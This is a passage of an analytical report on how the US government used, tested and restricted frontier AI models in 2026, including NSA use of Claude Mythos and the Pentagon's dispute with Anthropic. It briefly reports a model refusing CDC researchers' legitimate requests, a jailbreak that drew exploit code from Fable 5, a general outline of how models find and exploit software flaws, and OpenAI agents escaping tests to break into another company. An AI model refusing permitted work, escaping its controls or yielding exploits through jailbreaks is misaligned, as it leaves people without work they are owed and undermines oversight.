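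A model trained on classified data would also differ from the one civilians use. If the training made it much better at reading radar signals, for example, the government would have a military asset unavailable to ordinary customers. Trump's June memorandum allows agencies to use customised models and tells them to begin sharing data and models across secure networks. This is consistent with the reported plan but doesn't confirm that anyone has carried it out.

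### Use in operations

The clearest official confirmation of wartime use came in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said his forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools to sift through large amounts of data. He did not name the models. He said people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

Press reports based on unnamed sources were more specific. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. It had earlier reported that the armed forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in that raid is unclear. It might have helped to choose the route, or done something minor such as summarising documents.

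Using a language model to sort intelligence for an air campaign is weaponisation, even if a person approves every strike, because it helps one side fight the other. It is harder to establish whether the model changed the result, because the United States had far stronger forces than Venezuela or Iran and would have expected to win most engagements without it. A better test of its effect would compare similar units with and without the model, or measure how many of its suggested targets were wrong.

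### The NSA and Claude Mythos

The NSA has used Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability that earlier models largely lacked. Anthropic announced the first version in April 2026 but held it back from general release because of this ability. About 40 organisations received access, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, which notes that some people were sceptical of Anthropic's warnings.

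To find a flaw, a model can read a program's code and look for places where the program doesn't check data that it should. For example, a program might copy an incoming message into a space too small to hold it. The model then writes a message that should trigger the mistake, runs the program and examines what happens. If the program crashes, the model can adjust the message until the program carries out an attacker's instructions. Human experts work in much the same way, but they are few and each can study only a little code at a time. Mythos Preview could also link many such steps, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network.

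The NSA was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model, within weeks of its announcement, according to two unnamed sources in an Axios report summarised by The Decoder. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had been trying since February to stop buying from Anthropic and was arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security.

#### Tests at home and searches abroad

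In June the NSA reportedly found several weaknesses in its own systems during its tests. Gizmodo's headline, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026), overstates this finding, because discovering a flaw during an authorised test is different from breaking into a system while defenders try to prevent it. The NSA also knows how its own networks are connected and may have the source code, which would make the search much easier.

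Reports about offensive use are less certain. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported in June that Anthropic had sent about six engineers to help the NSA use the model. Ferreira's (2026) headline, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, describes the purpose as offensive. A Ukrainian report on the same story, *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), adds that it was unclear whether the NSA was actively using Mythos or the engineers in hacking operations.

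In August, the New York Times reported, again citing current and former officials, that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and was also interested in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Two summaries of the report differ on what the agency was doing about the foreign networks. According to Hindustan Times, it was searching for weaknesses in them. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, it was evaluating the model's ability to find such weaknesses. The difference matters because an evaluation could use a copy of a foreign network in an American laboratory, whereas a search would probably involve probing the real one.

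The NSA can search its own networks for flaws more easily than foreign ones. An attacker may have to work out from outside which programs and versions a network runs, and each probe could alert the defenders. But armies around the world use many of the same commercial products, so some flaws that the NSA finds in its own networks will also exist in foreign ones.

Suppose Mythos found 200 flaws in software on US military networks, and 120 of them were in software that rivals also used. To get those 120 fixed, the NSA would usually have to tell the software makers, whose updates would eventually protect the rivals too. If it kept the flaws secret, it could use them for spying, but American forces would remain exposed to anyone else who found them. The US government already has a procedure for weighing such choices, but officials would face them much more often with Mythos. A flaw kept secret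 would also lose its value sooner if a rival got a similar model within months.

The table shows how much support each claim about the NSA has.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The NSA wants access to every model | Its deputy director said so publicly |
| The NSA uses versions of Mythos | Axios and The New York Times reported it separately, from unnamed sources |
| Mythos found flaws in the NSA's own systems | Press reports, including Gizmodo |
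| Anthropic engineers work with the NSA | The Financial Times, from anonymous sources |
| The NSA uses Mythos to test US military networks | The New York Times, from current and former officials |
| The NSA uses Mythos to look for flaws in foreign networks | The same report, which Defense One and Hindustan Times describe differently |
| The NSA has used Mythos to break into a foreign network | No public confirmation |

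#### "Unilateral disarmament"

A senior official who had recently left the government compared giving up Mythos completely to "unilateral disarmament". The comparison implies that rivals would keep similar tools or soon acquire them. American experts cited by Hindustan Times estimate that China is about six months or less behind in developing advanced models. An official who accepted that estimate would expect to lose a short lead by stopping, with no assurance that China would stop too. The reasoning is the same in the large-prize version of the two-state game, where racing is better whatever the rival does.

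NSA officials also argued that finding and repairing flaws in US military systems would be much harder without Mythos. An official could sincerely believe this and have no interest in attacking anyone, but the Chinese government could still see the same tests as preparation for an attack.

A single phrase from an unnamed former official, who no longer has to answer for the policy, is weak evidence of what the whole government thinks. The government's decision to give the NSA exceptions to its restrictions on Anthropic, while officials were fighting the company in court, is stronger evidence. The NSA would have had little reason to ask for those exceptions if it had regarded Mythos as only a slight improvement on office software.

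#### "We want access to all the models"

In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models". He said the agency had used AI for decades but was now pushing harder because of what the newest models can do. He did not say which models it used or which companies it was talking to.

Defense One points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might send requests to a company's servers, run a copy of the model on its own computers, or only test whether a model could break into classified networks. Using a company's servers would be convenient, but the company could cut off the service or see the requests, and few spy agencies would want to reveal their targets. A copy on government computers would offer more privacy and control, and would be the most useful form of access for offensive work. Kosiba's statement shows that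 a senior official wants broad access, not that the NSA has it.

Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. A government that restricts a model can therefore hinder its own efforts to weaponise it, at least until the offices involved agree on exceptions.

### Slow uptake elsewhere

The NSA adopted Mythos quickly even though the Pentagon, its parent department, opposed the supplier. Most of the department seems to have moved more slowly. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said the department historically underused AI. Hegseth complained in January about working with models that were months or years old. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" to waive internal rules, and gave offices seven days to justify any refusal to share data with the Pentagon's AI office.

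Five months later, Trump was still telling agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff. Government Executive (2026) reported a growing view inside the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly. The officials who held this view wanted more spending and fewer rules, so they had a reason to exaggerate the delay. But the repeated instruction suggests that some offices had not followed the first one.

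Some of the delay comes from sensible precautions. A classified network needs approved computers, and security staff have to check that a new model won't leak what users tell it. Legal review also takes time, and Kosiba said that NSA staff would always have to check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. If a model produced 10,000 leads a day and each took six minutes to check, the agency would need 125 people checking leads full-time, eight hours a day. A more capable model would not remove this work unless the agency trusted it enough to check less.

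Mythos may also have been adopted faster partly because it differed from ordinary chatbots. A cyber unit that had never been able to search so much code would notice the benefit immediately, while an officer who already had a competent assistant to write briefings might save only a few minutes with a chatbot. One well-documented case of fast adoption can't establish a general rule, especially since the NSA had long experience with AI and a small group of expert users. But it does suggest that officials will work around their own rules to get a capability they badly want.

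Office use can still be valuable. If a tenth of the Pentagon's three million staff saved 15 minutes each working day, the department would gain 75,000 hours a day, the work of about 9,400 full-time employees. But using GenAI.mil to rewrite a leave policy is not weaponising AI, and a rival ministry could get much the same benefit from its own chatbot. An intelligence analyst might use the same service to find a missile unit, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of military use without a breakdown of what people do with them.

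Hegseth ordered officials to measure both usage and effects on missions, and to base future funding mainly on the results. The measurements could show which tools work, but they also give managers a reason to encourage unnecessary use. A unit could double its count of AI requests by having AI summarise every email. Effects on missions are harder to inflate but harder to measure, and the results are likely to be secret.

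Public evidence of failure is scarcer than evidence of adoption. Officials announce launches, and people who favour a tool have reason to tell reporters about its successes. A commander who acted on a false summary would have much less reason to publicise the mistake, and the details might be classified. Biden's memorandum listed poor performance and excessive trust in AI output among the risks agencies had to monitor, so officials expected such failures. How often they have happened in secret work is unknown.

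## Limits on access and information in the United States in 2026

While the NSA was trying out Mythos in the summer of 2026, other parts of the US government were limiting who could use frontier models and what the public could learn about them. In June, President Trump ordered a classified test of models' hacking ability, officials told a government testing centre to stop publishing its findings, and the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. These decisions are the most direct evidence so far on the prediction that national security actors would restrict a superintelligence.

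### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their 5.2 successors, they were one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

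At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The department's order applied only to foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic could not rely on location, because the order applied to a French student in Boston but not to an American in Paris. Many requests also arrive through other companies' software, so Anthropic may see a business account but not the person using it. If a check had wrongly passed just one in a thousand of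 50 million foreign users, 50,000 would still have had access. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone the same day and left its older ones running.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They worded their requests in a particular way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Programmers make such requests every day, but attackers could also use the answers.

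Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the ban did not deny foreign users any capability described in the Amazon report. Anthropic added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over jailbreaks this narrow would stop almost all new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

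Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look trivial. However, Amazon and the government both had the report and could have contradicted Anthropic's account.

Officials may also have had a better reason for concern than the report itself. Only Fable's safeguards kept ordinary customers from a model that, according to Anthropic, could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A serious jailbreak might follow a minor one, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

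On 26 June the Commerce Department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. If 1% of attempts got through independently, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier addressed one technique and did little about the larger worry that somebody would find a universal jailbreak.

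Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. By its own account, Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to assign technical staff to help them. It would also report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat reports before publishing them and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government research. Some of this cooperation was already nearly two years old, so the ban did not produce all of it, but when the ban was lifted after 18 days, the government had promises with no end date.

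### Why use inside the country can count as an export

When a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The rule exists because a ban on emailing engine designs to a foreign engineer would achieve little if he could read them in an American office and then fly home. It normally exempts permanent residents and refugees, but Anthropic's summary of the June order mentions no exemptions.

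In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The department's order had therefore been a licence requirement, so in principle Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve particular foreigners. That might have worked for a few dozen researchers but not for millions of customers.

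The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It was also a broad use of the law, because Fable's users never see its weights or learn how to build it, whereas an engineer who studies a blueprint learns how to build the engine. In earlier advice on cloud computing, the Commerce Department had generally treated remote use of a provider's computers as a service, not as an export of the software on them. The department would have a stronger case for restricting answers that contained sensitive technology, such as attack code, but the order also covered foreigners' harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe. Anthropic complied, and the department lifted the order before any court could rule on it.

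Export controls are usually weak evidence that a government would restrict its own citizens, and this case is only slightly stronger evidence. Americans lost Fable because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and review their access. Developers and customers that do so could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, which would make it easier for a government to keep a much stronger model from foreigners.

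### The order of 2 June and its classified benchmark

A week before Fable's launch, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers of advanced AI for early access to their models. It gave security agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning a fixed set of tasks such as finding a flaw in a program and writing a working attack. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers could fall below it.

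The table shows which steps a developer can refuse, based on the text that the White House published.

| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the tests and the threshold | Security agencies and the Treasury | No |
| Label a model as covered | Director of the NSA, after consulting others | No |
| Tell the developer the results | The agencies, "as appropriate" | It can't insist on hearing them |
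| Hand over a model for up to 30 days | Developer | Yes |
| Choose trusted partners for early access | Developer and government together | Yes |

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that a developer could decline to join the programme but could not refuse the label. The NSA can test a model through an ordinary account once it is released, so refusing early access may only delay the label.

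The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. The public may wait longer if those partners also get early access. Trump had rejected the earlier draft, which set a 90-day period, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases.

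The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for releasing them. This may reflect the limits of the president's power rather than restraint. Collin Hogue-Spears, of the security company Black Duck, argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) that a voluntary scheme is the most a president can create without Congress, because existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for making developers submit their models.

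The Commerce Department stopped a release anyway, ten days after Trump signed the order. This was probably consistent with the order's text, which disclaims new licensing powers but leaves existing ones in place. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model now knows that the department can require an export licence by letter. Lutnick wrote after the ban that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government preview before their wider release in July. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls that preview "government-mandated", although the voluntary framework did not yet exist. The testing scheme is officially voluntary, but a developer that wants to launch without disruption has good reason to take part.

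The scheme could still miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that federal systems holding details of models and their flaws might attract attackers. Spies who breached those systems could find in one place the sensitive knowledge the scheme is meant to protect.

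### A framework that only some companies have seen

The White House announced at the start of August that its AI framework was ready, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. Companies that were not invited had to rely on leaks.

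Most of what the public knows comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites several people briefed on the meetings. A covered model has to be closed-source, meaning outsiders can't download it. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either of these terms, so a small laboratory can't tell whether its next model would qualify.

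During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that earlier proposals for governing AI often overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. This would matter a great deal with a superintelligence, because a company could use it for months to design weapons, trade shares or build a successor without releasing it. But officials asked for models as close to release as possible, so a company can use one internally for as long as it likes before the review begins.

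Critics disagree about what is wrong with the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter rules, said it can't protect the public if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer, who wants fewer rules, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, did not want oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus". Some of the secrecy protects the companies, since the June order promises to keep their intellectual property confidential. That is a reason to withhold details of a particular model, but not the general rules.

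The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents around the end of October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Allies have also had trouble getting access. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a press report that in September the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from British government testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure. If the report is accurate, the delay was temporary, because the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's 5.2 models before their release in November. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners,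 and if the White House delayed British access to models that are better at hacking, it would probably delay access to a superintelligence for longer.

### The halt to published evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, was the government's main civilian tester of frontier models. By May 2026 it had agreements with five leading developers and had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also gave it versions with weaker safeguards so it could see what the models could do without them.

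On 9 June, the day Fable came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented Trump's order. The headline linked the decision to growing national security concerns. That is plausible, since published test results can show rivals which abilities are within reach. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* also describes a fight inside the White House over who would review the strongest models. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A struggle between offices may therefore have contributed to the pause, along with security concerns.

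Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish again where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should have a role and that adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that published evaluations help American researchers, and that CAISI had used them to warn businesses about security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Budd shared the administration's aim of beating China but thought this much secrecy would hinder it.

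CAISI still published some of its work. On 23 July it and its British counterpart released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a new Chinese model. In the autumn, under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it worked with the NSA and another agency on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their controls. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft method for measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what people could already do.

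Yet the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre in November as having stopped publishing its research. The most likely explanation is that the centre still publishes guidance, methods and the occasional finding about a Chinese model, but no longer reports on American frontier models. A security agency would probably do the same, because publishing a rival's abilities reveals nothing about its own. But one assessment of a Chinese model is weak evidence for that conclusion, because Kimi's developer lets people download its models, so the testers had no secret to protect.

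Neglect may explain part of the silence. Associated Press reports that the centre has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

Outsiders who want to know about a new American model now have to rely on its developer, private testers or the British government. A hospital choosing a model can't find out whether the NSA labelled it as covered, whether the developer let the government test it, what the testers found or what changed before release. If officials say nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether they found it safe or never examined it.

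Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers can train their models on any that become public, but this doesn't justify hiding the results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Scale withheld the test data but published its findings from about 30 frontier models, the best of which answered around 67% of the questions correctly. An NSA benchmark might contain secret software flaws and need more protection, but the agency could still publish a list of covered models without revealing those flaws.

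### Open-weight models

Also on 4 August, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted American open-source AI to be competitive and to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth" (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*). He was talking about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The new testing framework excludes these models and, according to Axios, includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict them after release.

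This policy is hard to reconcile with a government intent on restricting AI, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. But Cairncross wanted to make American open models competitive, which implies that they weren't yet. The United States similarly shared a weaker GPS signal and kept the best one for its forces. Officials also see worldwide use as a source of power, since other countries would then build on American standards. Intelligence agencies would gain less from this than they did from the spread of American internet companies, because a downloaded model can run on a user's own computer without sending data to the United States.

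A better test would come if an American company wanted to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. The framework would not apply to such a release, and export law generally exempts published information. Officials may have seen this gap, since they told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Even an extended framework would do little about Chinese open-weight models, whose developers have no reason to volunteer them for an American review.

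### Three explanations for the restrictions

The restrictions could be a response that any government would make to a new cyber capability. They could instead be part of a quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had been trying to drop as a supplier since February. Or officials may have been improvising. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits the main events.

| Event | Cyber capability | Quarrel with Anthropic | Improvisation |
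|---|---|---|---|
| Trump ordered hacking tests two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | Fits well | Neutral | Neutral |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also had a government preview | Fits well | Fits badly | Neutral |
| The ban followed a jailbreak that gave access to abilities weaker models shared | Fits badly | Fits well | Fits well |
| The letter gave no details, took effect at once and lapsed within three weeks | Fits badly | Neutral | Fits well |
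| The testing scheme leaves out open-weight models | Fits badly | Neutral | Fits fairly well |

The hacking abilities of AI models best explain why the government built a testing scheme at all. The scheme applies to every leading closed developer, covers only hacking, and followed a demonstration of new hacking abilities rather than years of lobbying. Officials hostile to Anthropic would not have needed a procedure that also burdened OpenAI and Google.

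Improvisation explains the haste and confusion of the ban. Government testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the Commerce Department shut the model down three days after it. The ban even cut off parts of the NSA, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called it chaotic within days. Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. Improvisation explains less well why officials chose to keep the model from foreigners, since they could also have done nothing.

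Officials' quarrel with Anthropic may have made them more willing to believe that its product was dangerous. No comparable export order against OpenAI is publicly known, even though its agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, in July. This is limited evidence of bias, because those agents escaped during OpenAI's own tests and an export ban would not have stopped them. The government also dropped the ban on Anthropic's product quickly, which would be odd if it had mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic.

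By early December 2026 the export controls were still off and Anthropic was selling the successors to both models. The government was also willing to publicise some dangerous discoveries. On 2 December the NSA said that leading AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption systems in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The next day, at a meeting about its voluntary accord with AI companies, the White House said that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. American networks presumably used the same systems, and with several companies already involved, the NSA could not have counted on keeping the weaknesses secret for long, though as an agency that intercepts messages it might have preferred to.

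A jailbreak of an OpenAI or Google model as capable as Mythos 5 would help to separate the explanations. If the Commerce Department barred foreigners from that model too, the structural explanation would be much stronger. If the department quietly asked the company for a new classifier instead, the June ban would look more like a hasty decision about a company that officials already distrusted.

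## Government control over AI developers in the United States

In 2026 the US government also tried to decide what AI developers could forbid their military customers to do. The main case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and a judge published much of the correspondence. Politicians also discussed public ownership of shares in AI companies, and in the autumn the White House persuaded the largest developers to sign a voluntary safety accord.

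### A contract for "all lawful uses"

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 and had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret clearance. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude or block their requests.

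In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, spent three months exchanging draft wording.

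On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential rather than dangerous, and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the restrictions.

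Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to stop, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, a military supplier, from hosting Claude for a bank.

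The formal decision on 3 March was narrower, excluding Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's sensitive systems, directly or through contractors. The next morning Michael sent Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". By then the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies had begun ending their use of Claude.

### Who should decide how a model is used in war

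The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within limits that Congress sets. Michael said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either restriction. A commander facing incoming missiles might not have time to call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that if it supplies a critical system and reserves control over lawful military uses, commanders can't be certain the system will be available.

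This argument has some merit on democratic grounds. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Congress can ban a use of AI by every agency and supplier, whereas a company's policy covers only its own product, and the company can change it at any time.

Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the restrictions by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been. It could never employ enough analysts to assemble them into a profile of every citizen, but an AI system could do this cheaply. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

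Anthropic has more standing to make the first argument, about reliability, than the second, about surveillance. A developer that has tested its model may know better than its customer when the model fails. How much surveillance the law should allow is a political question on which Anthropic has no special authority, though it may refuse to take part in that surveillance. The Pentagon's standard isn't neutral either, because the government's own lawyers first decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the people under surveillance may never learn enough to sue.

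OpenAI, which took over much of Anthropic's military work, describes its own contracts in similar terms. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said in July that these contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It also said that companies should help to inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone". If the Pentagon accepted those limits, Anthropic's two conditions can't have been unacceptable in themselves. The exact wording may explain why the Pentagon responded differently to the two companies. A clause that forbids only what the law already forbids is compatible with "all lawful uses", but Anthropic wanted its limits to cover uses that no law prohibited.

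### Two laws and two results

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court in California | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
| 8 April | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the exclusion under the second law |
| 27 August | California | Ruled the measures before it unlawful and blocked them permanently |
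| 25 September | Washington, D.C. | Upheld the exclusion under the second law, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Michael had warned in a memo that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't, because a deployed model doesn't change, the company has no access to it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model that outsiders can't fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had become hostile in the press.

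Lin concluded that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them, which violated its right to free speech, and that they had given it no proper chance to respond before they acted. She said Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's friendly email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

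The Washington court refused to suspend the exclusion in April, when the United States was at war with Iran. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during the fighting.

The September decision depended largely on the wording of the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The law in the California case concerns what an "adversary" might do to a military system, while the second covers "any person" who might sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic argued that manipulation had to be malicious, like the sabotage listed beside it. Two of the three judges disagreed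 because they thought it was enough that Anthropic's training methods could make Claude refuse a task, even if the company couldn't alter the model after delivery.

The two courts also interpreted the same events differently. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had used the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeal judges treated the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail when soldiers relied on it, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They also found that the Pentagon had acted because negotiations had failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

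Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces is not a supply chain risk under this law. In its analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the majority's reasoning could also apply to a haulage company that refused to send drivers into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a customer that didn't pay.

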